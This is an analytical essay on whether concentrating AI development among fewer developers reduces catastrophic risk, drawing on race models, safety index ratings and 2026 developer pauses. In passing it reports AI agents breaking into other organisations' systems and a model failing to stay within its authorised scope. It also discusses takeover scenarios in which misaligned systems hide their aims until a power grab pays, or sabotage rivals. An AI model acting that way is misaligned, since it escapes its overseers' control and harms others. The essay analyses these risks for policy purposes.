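If developers' failures are perfectly correlated, neither the number of developers nor the choice between the any-failure and one-success rules affects the risk. Otherwise, concentrating development among fewer developers greatly reduces the risk under the any-failure rule and greatly increases it under the one-success rule. D4 follows from equal odds only if failures are almost perfectly correlated or only the leader's result matters.

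#### When any failure is fatal

A popular argument for having fewer projects assumes the any-failure rule. In this argument, building an advanced AI system is like drawing a ball from an urn that holds aligned and misaligned systems. Nobody knows the proportions, but one misaligned system could be catastrophic, so the world should draw as few balls as possible.

The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If a misaligned system can do far more harm than an equally powerful aligned one can prevent, then building an aligned system three months before someone builds a misaligned one doesn't help much. People are easy to kill and can't be restored from a backup, and a system that could credibly threaten a few powerful people might not need to kill many. But wiping out humanity with current technology would be very hard, so the any-failure rule is more plausible for future systems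 than for present ones.

The urn also makes it easy to confuse the number of developers with the number of draws. If one company built five systems, each with an independent 20% risk, the total risk would be the same 67% as if five companies built one each. Having a single developer lowers this risk only if it builds fewer dangerous systems or makes each one safer than the last. Without rivals, it could take as long as it liked to inspect each system and use the good ones for alignment research before building another, but it could also choose to build faster.

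Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a more careful case that the number of developers matters. Once some developers can build AI systems capable of seeking power, he expects that more and more will be able to, unless someone actively prevents it. He names the ease of alignment as one source of correlation between developers. Extra developers add little danger if alignment is easy enough that systems are safe by default, but if safety takes real caution, each one raises the chance that somebody falls short, perhaps by trusting its system too much or by caring more about profit than about harm to others. Developers that neglect safety might pull ahead because they can spend more on making their systems powerful, though he notes that responsible developers may have more money and talent.

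Carlsmith, however, thinks an alignment failure somewhere would lead to catastrophe only if the misaligned system also succeeded in gaining power, which he does not consider inevitable.

#### When only the leader counts

The leader's result would determine the outcome for everyone if its system became powerful enough to stop or take control of the others. This could happen if the system rapidly improved itself, because its advantage would grow with each round of improvement. A short lead in time could then become a very large lead in ability.

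How likely this is depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with the leader's head start. If each round needs a new training run of three to six months, a leader that is four months ahead completes only about one round before its nearest rival begins the same process. Diminishing returns from each round would also let rivals catch up. Even a much more capable system would need a way to gain control, such as sabotaging rivals' computers, before those rivals improved their defences.

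If nobody pulls ahead like this, many systems of similar power will exist together, and some combination of the any-failure and one-success rules will apply. Developers could then learn from the first system's mistakes, but competition might favour the systems that spend the least effort on helping people.

The leader's result can also decide everything in a less dramatic way, if other companies build on its system or copy its methods closely enough to copy its faults. There are then many developers but in effect only one draw. In either case, D4 is right about the number of developers as long as the odds are equal. If the odds are unequal, the choice of leader matters more under this rule than under any other. The risk is 10% if the leader fails 10% of the time, and 50% if it fails half the time.

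#### When one success protects everyone

The one-success rule would hold if aligned systems could reliably contain misaligned ones, or if the first developer to solve alignment could get everyone else to use its solution before their systems became dangerous. Publishing the method might be enough, or a convincing demonstration that ordinary training produces dangerous systems might persuade governments to stop the others. But the developer might keep its method as a valuable trade secret, and the evidence might be too technical or ambiguous to persuade governments in time.

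Carlsmith gives several reasons to think containment could work. By the time dangerous systems exist, people will have better ways to detect and resist them, including help from other AI systems. A misaligned system may need money, computing power and secrecy, and it may have to compete with other misaligned systems that want different things. Early failures could also lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have restrained technologies before, for example by cutting back on nuclear power in some countries after accidents and by refusing to clone humans.

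He also gives reasons for doubt. If the safe method reduces performance, people who use aligned systems for defence will have weaker systems than their opponents, unless everyone accepts the same reduction. A misaligned system might behave well for a long time after release, until an attempt to seize power was worth the risk. Clear warnings don't always lead to action. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, for example, and climate change is still getting worse.

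Correlated failure makes containment harder because it leaves few aligned systems to help contain the misaligned ones. If the most capable systems are nearly all misaligned and also run most of the economy, Carlsmith considers humanity's position "tenuous", whether one system dominates or many compete. In the table, the mixed case raises the risk under the one-success rule from 0.03% to 10%, and nearly all of this comes from the possibility that nobody succeeds.

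#### When aligned systems sometimes succeed

The truth may be that aligned systems contain misaligned ones some of the time. Let c be the probability that they do, given that at least one developer has succeeded and at least one has failed. Then

risk = P(all fail) + (1 − c) × P(some fail and some succeed)

With c = 0 this is the any-failure rule, and with c = 1 it is the one-success rule. Five independent developers with a 20% risk each are together as risky as one such developer when c is about 70%. In the mixed case, the break-even point is about 75%. Five developers are safer than one only when c is above the break-even point.

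When two developers have equal odds of failure, adding the second makes the world safer if an aligned system has more than a 50% chance of containing a misaligned one, and more dangerous if the chance is lower. This break-even point stays at exactly 50% however strongly their failures are correlated. The second developer is as likely to succeed where the first fails, which adds an aligned system that might stop the failure, as to fail where the first succeeds, which adds a misaligned system. Stronger correlation makes both cases rarer, so it reduces how much the second developer matters but does not change whether that developer raises or lowers risk. With five developers, correlation shifts the break-even point a little, but containment still matters much more.

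### Equally careful developers who disagree

The urn argument is about developers whose systems turn out differently, but the number of developers can also matter when they merely disagree about whether to build. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who want only what is best for everyone, and who can each take some action that affects everyone. If each acts on personal judgement, the group still takes the action more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides.

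Suppose building a certain system now would be a mistake, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates the value with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and builds if its estimate is positive. A single developer would build it 16% of the time. With five, the chance that at least one builds it is 58%, although all five are equally careful and well informed. Real companies also have commercial reasons to build, which would presumably make the problem worse.

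*The Unilateralist's Curse* proposes a principle of conformity that discourages acting alone, but critics have attacked both the diagnosis and this remedy. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every group of agents, because agents who know they are fallible would act more cautiously. The five-developer example supports this. If all five required an estimate above 0.83 before building, the chance of building the bad system would fall back to 16%, and they would still build a good system, with a true value of 1, more than 98% of the time. If only one developer raised its standard, the chance of building the bad system would fall only from 58% to 52%.

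*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the remedy, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Discouraging people from acting alone can block good actions as well as bad ones. The objection is weaker when one mistake could be irreversible, as under the any-failure rule, than when others can correct it.

### When one developer is much worse than the rest

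Real developers probably don't face equal odds. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of failing and one has a 50% chance. If their failures are independent and any failure is fatal, the total risk is 67%. If the riskiest developer stops, the total risk falls to 34%.

Under the any-failure rule, improving a careful developer lowers the total risk much less than improving the careless one. If one of the four careful developers became perfect, the total risk would fall only from 67% to 64%. If instead the fifth became as careful as the other four, the risk would fall to 41%. A careful leader therefore helps mainly if it can change what the careless developer does.

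Correlation can make the least careful developer matter even more. Suppose the four careful developers all fail together, and only when the fifth also fails. The total risk is then 50%, the same as the fifth developer's own risk, and it falls to 10% if that developer stops.

How failures combine matters here too. If one success protects everyone, the fifth developer is a small extra safeguard, because disaster would require all five to fail.

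Having fewer developers removes the riskiest developer's risk only if that developer stops, and mergers don't favor the more cautious developer. If the developer with a 50% risk were the only one left, the total risk would be lower than with all five developers but higher than with only the four careful ones.

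## What carelessness means and how developers differ in it

A developer is *careless* when it makes less effort than it could have and less than the risk called for. A developer with a 50% chance of failing is not necessarily careless, since it may have chosen a training method that nobody knew to be dangerous, or it may lack the people to do better.

What the risk called for depends on how large a chance of failure people will accept. In the formula used earlier, a developer that wants its chance of failure to be no higher than p needs an effort of at least

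e = d + ln((1 − p) / p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. On the middling problem (d = 1), accepting a 5% chance of failure calls for an effort of about 3.9, and accepting 1% calls for 5.6. The careful developer in the earlier table reached only 2 and failed 27% of the time. If 2 was the best it could manage, its laboratory work was not careless. But effort includes readiness to stop, and this developer could have stopped. Building anyway was careless unless a 27% risk was acceptable.

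### Four ways to fall short

*Ignorance* means not knowing of a risk. It is careless only if the developer should have known, either because a check it could have run would have revealed the risk or because other researchers had already described it. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company then built new tests from those failures. A developer can be forgiven for missing a kind of failure that nobody had seen before, but not for running the old tests on the next model and missing it again.

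*Gambling* means knowing of a risk and going ahead. The developer xAI may have done this with its Grok 4 model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that xAI's draft safety policy set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final policy, published in August 2025, had no such limits. xAI may have dropped them because it thought they were badly chosen or because they were inconvenient, and an outsider can't tell which.

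*Incapacity* means knowing of a risk but lacking the skill or money to deal with it. It excuses poor results but not the decision to build, because a developer that knows it can't deal with the risk and builds anyway is gambling. Incapacity still matters when choosing which developer should lead, since a well-meaning developer with a tiny safety team may be more dangerous than a richer one that cares less.

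A *mistake* is a slip that happens despite good procedures, such as a typing error that two reviewers overlook. Every organisation makes some, so a single mistake is weak evidence of how careful it is. How often mistakes happen and how quickly someone notices them are better evidence.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a safety-minded firm tests a model's hacking skills on what it believes is a sealed network, but a wrong setting leaves a way out to the internet. Anthropic had trouble of roughly this kind in 2026. If the firm had sensible checks that happened to fail, the wrong setting is a mistake. But checking whether a machine can reach the internet takes minutes. A firm that runs dangerous tests without doing so, or leaves the setting wrong for months because nobody reads the logs, lacks rigour, however cautious it is about AI. It has made less effort than it could have and less than the risk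 called for.

The second case is a firm that accepts a 20% risk of catastrophe because its rival would accept 50%. The firm is knowingly gambling, but the gamble may be reasonable. If its system replaces the rival's, the risk to the world falls from 50% to 20%. If both firms build, the risk rises from 50% to 60%, assuming that either system's failure would be catastrophic and that the two failures are independent. The firm therefore needs good reason to think that going first will stop its rival, and it may be tempted to think so because it wants to build. The rival may be making the same calculation, believing that its own risk is 20% and the firm's is 50%.

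The comparison also justifies only the decision to build. A firm is still careless if it skips another month of work that would cut the 20% to 15% without giving up the lead. A firm that passes all these tests is not careless, yet it leaves the world with a 20% chance of catastrophe, so AI development would not be safe just because no developer was careless.

### How outside reviewers grade developers

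People outside a company can rarely tell ignorance from gambling, so comparisons of developers rely mostly on what the companies publish. The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each of them a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains:

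- risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers
- current harms, which covers scores on safety benchmarks, past incidents and military use
- safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for finding and limiting catastrophic risks
- existential safety, which covers plans and research for systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability, which covers legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
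- information sharing, which covers openness about models and risks, and positions on regulation

Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in China, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They used absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against one another, and each decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0. The table also gives the scores from the previous edition, the winter issue of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

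| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
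| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, and reviewers credited it for a fuller safety framework and more testing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and they criticised it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. OpenAI dropped a letter grade, but its score fell by only 0.03. That difference means very little, especially as the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the winter.

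The spread from 2.66 to 0.33 supports E2, the claim that developers differ in caution, rigour and resources. The three leaders differ much less, and the differences have shrunk. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind fell from 0.88 in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65 a year later. In existential safety, the domain closest to alignment failure, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. Reviewers found that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. If the choice of leader is among these three, the index gives only a weak reason to prefer one of them.

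The grades also measure published practice and policy, and are weak evidence of whether the systems are safe. Only the current-harms domain covers model behavior, mostly through standard benchmarks, and reviewers warned that passing these shows little more than basic functioning. The institute cannot check companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out the protection of model files against theft because companies rarely disclose this, and it concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture.

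Openness probably raises a company's grade for reasons that have little to do with care. The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places, and the four that did not took the bottom four. Not answering may be a sign of indifference, but it also left reviewers with less to give credit for, and answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, objected that the method does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Chinese companies are subject to binding national rules and publish fewer voluntary commitments, so reviewers received a summary of those rules with the evidence.

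Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, offer a second rating. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%. The Emirati company G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most could do far better using practices that already exist, and not doing so is part of what carelessness means.

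Some of the gaps match the four ways of falling short. No company commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk it has not already listed, which leaves room for ignorance. Every company scores below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept, so nobody can work out how much effort its own standard requires or tell when it is gambling. The frameworks are also vague about loss of control, and mostly describe research the companies hope to do instead of safeguards they will use.

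Both ratings rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, although its own reviewers assigned the scores. Much of the difference between the ratings comes from their methods. Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings because its written commitments are more explicit, whereas the institute also counts testing, research and openness, and DeepMind does more of those. SaferAI's scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

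Written commitments are a poor guide to conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) rates sixteen companies on eight promises AI companies made to the US government in 2023. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for reporting their safety evaluations. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that companies were best at keeping promises about marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting model files. Their effort did not match the risk, because a stolen model is much more dangerous than an unlabelled picture.

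### What developers gave up in 2026

Giving something up is stronger evidence of a company's caution than publishing a policy, because a careless company would not make the same sacrifice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI went further, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume only after a review. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring system, which checks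 models' internal activity, reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors, which is one measure of the safety tax.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the top level in its safety framework. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not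 reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These were real sacrifices for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but they were short, and most followed a failure that had already harmed someone else. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run that used tools. Whether that was careless depends on what the company knew about the unmonitored runs, which it hasn't disclosed in its posts. OpenAI also kept its place at the front despite the delays, with GPT-6.2 Astra among the leading models by November. We still don't know what a developer would do if stopping meant losing the lead.

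Anthropic's record is more mixed. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. But earlier that month, it had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

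Anthropic had also given up its best-known promise, a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new version, it would consider a pause partly in light of what its competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that the world might be less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards. A firm makes the same argument when it accepts a 20% risk because its rival would accept 50%.

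Dropping a pledge does not by itself lower effort, and a company that no longer intends to keep a pledge is at least more honest if it withdraws it. But Anthropic's pledge let outsiders see when the company was gambling, and the new wording makes that harder. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own commitments to pause. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, partly because pause commitments are a small part of one of the six domains scored.

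OpenAI's framework already allowed it to relax its requirements if competitors did, and its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Yet OpenAI made the larger pause. This is weak evidence, because it covers only a few weeks of one year and OpenAI had the larger incident to respond to. Still, someone using the frameworks to predict which company was most likely to stop would probably have picked Anthropic.

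### Whether care can prevent accidents

Sociologists and political scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether any amount of care can keep a hazardous technology safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow started the dispute with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A cooling pump failed, and valves that workers had left closed after maintenance blocked the backup supply. A relief valve also stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had shut. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

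Each fault was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways its operators don't expect and can't see at the time, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in a system with both properties, however careful the operators are. Extra safety devices make the system more complex. A complex system needs people on the spot who can improvise, but a tightly coupled one needs strict central control, and an organisation can't fully have both. He thought society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

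Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. American aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant ran dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations and attributed their safety records to their leaders' commitment to safety, constant training and overlapping checks. Authority also moved to whoever was closest to the problem. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop landings if they see a hazard.

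Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. In the archives he found a long series of near misses. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland. The air force kept a bomber flying there to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that if the connection to the base was lost, commanders could tell whether the cause was a fault or a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the base, the crash could have cut the connection and looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that the military learned less from its near misses than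 the Berkeley theory predicted, partly because people had reasons to play down their own errors.

AI research clusters have some of the features Perrow described. Many agents run code at machine speed on shared computers, and a fault in one service can let them into others. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in partly by isolating workloads from one another and removing shared services that might be vulnerable, which in Perrow's terms loosens the coupling. It has also added layers of protection and expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Thule is a reason for caution, because a guard can introduce new kinds of failure. A guard model that shares its training with the models it watches may also share their faults.

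The Berkeley research suggests looking at who can stop the work. OpenAI staff must pause a suspicious run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, which is similar to the flight deck rule. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

The analogy has limits. The accidents Perrow describes happen when parts break or interact badly, but a misaligned system could cause a disaster even if every part works as designed. Carrier crews also learned from thousands of landings, whereas AI developers may have to succeed on the first critical try.

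Sagan's evidence does not support D3 either. He showed that a careful organisation still ran serious risks, but he did not compare it with a careless one in charge of the same weapons. Perrow himself later attributed several disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak and Chernobyl, less to complexity than to leaders who had not tried very hard.

The safest reading is that complexity puts a floor under the risk. If a share f of developers would suffer a disastrous accident whatever their effort, the formula becomes

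P = f + (1 − f) / (1 + exp(e − d))

A 5% floor raises the careful developer's risk on the middling problem from 27% to 31% and the careless developer's from 73% to 74%, which narrows the gap between them only from 46 points to 44. A 50% floor would halve the gap. On the easy problem, a 5% floor would raise the careful developer's risk from 0.25% to 5.2% and the careless developer's from 1.8% to 6.7%, and most of the risk would come from accidents that neither could have prevented.

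## How competition affects every developer's caution

A developer may also cut corners because it expects a rival to overtake it otherwise. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) read the exchange as a sign that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

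The third explanation is that competition makes developers careless. If so, a developer's caution depends more on its situation than on its character, and the differences that reviewers find between companies may shrink when a rival is close behind. E3 would then be weaker, and the number of competing developers and whether they are under a common rule would matter more than which one is ahead.

The argument from difficulty also has a flaw, because racing developers might take less care if alignment were easier. The formula used so far excludes this possibility by treating difficulty and effort as independent.

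Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from mathematical models, which show only what follows from their assumptions. The central assumption is that racing developers give up some safety to gain speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats this as an assumption, though one that many authors have argued for.

### When the winner's safety sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple race model that later papers routinely cite. Several developers compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk depends only on the winner's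 safety level, so the model is a case of the leader rule.

Every developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is the *enmity* between developers. When h = 1, a developer considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and when h = 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own.

In the simplest version, developers know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × h, so the expected gain is εsh/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal developers, that happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Developers stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

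s = μ / (hn)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster with enmity at its maximum of 1.

| Weight of skill | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Low (μ = 0.5) | 75% | 90% |
| Medium (μ = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| High (μ = 2) | 0% | 60% |

The number μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is high, capability mostly decides who wins, and a developer gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the developer who takes the biggest risk wins, and the only equilibrium is for developers to take no precautions. Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling μ.

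The developers in this model all have the same aims, and each would lose everything in a disaster, yet the five in the middle row accept an 80% chance of one. None of them is reckless by temperament, and replacing any of them with another would not change the risk.

The difficulty of alignment affects caution through μ, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret as the difficulty of building the system relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If full safety becomes twice as hard to achieve while the system stays as hard to build, μ halves. Five developers that would have chosen a safety level of 40% then choose 20%. A harder alignment problem therefore makes developers less careful as well as giving them more safety work.

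A developer's caution also depends on the size of its lead. If all developers know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins and sets its safety level to its lead over the second divided by h. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 30%, whichever developer holds it. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing one another's capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average. With two developers and μ = 1, it raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, arguing that developers who learn that they are far apart will compete less, while those who learn that they are close may race to the bottom.

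Having more developers in a race can sometimes make it safer. When each developer knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win against more competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two developers to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. They still think that merging teams is usually the most helpful way to change the number of developers.

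Reducing what the winner keeps can also lower the pressure. Under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study, developers promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If they pledged half and valued those causes as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. In the middle row of the table, the risk would then fall from 50% to zero for two developers, but only from 80% to 60% for five. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so it works like a rule that limits the prize for all of them.

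In this model, a developer can always achieve complete safety by making a known sacrifice. The model therefore leaves out the pessimists' case, in which no amount of care is enough. It also leaves out time, so a developer cannot learn anything by waiting.

### What a month of waiting is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, includes time and learning in its model of the race between AI developers. The model covers a *takeoff period* that starts when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and the developer chooses how much goes to capability research.

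The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from using a capable system and accumulates with every month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and accumulates with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge S multiplies both parts by exp(−S). A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

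A developer that goes slower therefore knows more at each level of capability but also spends more months exposed to the hazard there. Gan calls the net benefit *the value of a month*, V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period. If safety research taught developers nothing, V would be negative and they would have no reason to wait.

Under the any-failure rule, a catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who arrive together wins it 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

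Racing developers speed up until

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle that a month's delay must clear before a developer will accept it. It has two parts.

- Nr is the number of developers N times the monthly discount rate r, which measures how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25%. The multiplication by N is there because each developer counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds and ignores the rest. With three developers, this part is 0.75%.
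- κ(N − 1)π is the pull of the prize. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds against one rival, N − 1 is the number of rivals it can take the prize from, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this part is 7.5%.

Three racing developers will wait another month only if that lowers the total hazard by about 0.083, or 8.3% a month. Under a common rule they all slow down together, so no developer's odds of winning change and none can ignore part of the hazard. The required reduction is then r, or 0.25%, about 1/33 as large.

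| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In Gan's model, the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers, so going from three to two lowers the risk by 22 points only because the two race less. This counts against D4, since concentration helps here even though all developers have the same odds. A common rule lowers the risk far more, but it almost halts capability research, and Gan chose it to maximise the developers' joint profits, leaving out customers and the rest of society.

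The row for three racing developers is an input to the model. Gan took the 18-month takeoff period and the 75% risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability, and chose κ to produce that split. The model adds the comparison with the other rows, which depends on these inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 points, to 3.8%, instead of by 69 points. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed race an equilibrium.

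The model also assumes that developers are identical and that each chooses a fixed research share. It counts danger only during the takeoff period, so a misaligned system that waits until afterwards to act does no harm in the model. This is one working paper, not a consensus, and other economists might make different choices on each of these points.

#### Better developers or a smaller prize

Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two causes of racing were removed, which roughly tests whether caution depends on developers' character. If every developer counted all of the hazard its own research adds but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. If developers stayed as selfish as before but speed no longer helped them win the prize, it would instead fall to 12%. In this case, removing the advantage of speed reduces the risk much more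 than making developers conscientious.

With a 25% risk at full speed, the order reverses, and Gan's figures imply a risk of about 8% with conscientious developers and 10% without the contest. So whether competition matters more than character depends on how dangerous the technology is. The conscientious developers here care about one another's losses but not about anyone else's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took society's losses into account.

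The share of the risk due to competition, like the share due to carelessness, depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Competition accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first and 39% if he removes it second.

### When one developer slows down

Slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer. Gan held one of three developers at a lower research share and let the other two adjust.

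| One developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three slowed down as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the top row, one developer almost stops capability research and the risk falls by 18 points, about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Most of this comes from the developer's own restraint. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 61%, because each developer accounts for a third of the industry's hazard in the model. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only about four more points.

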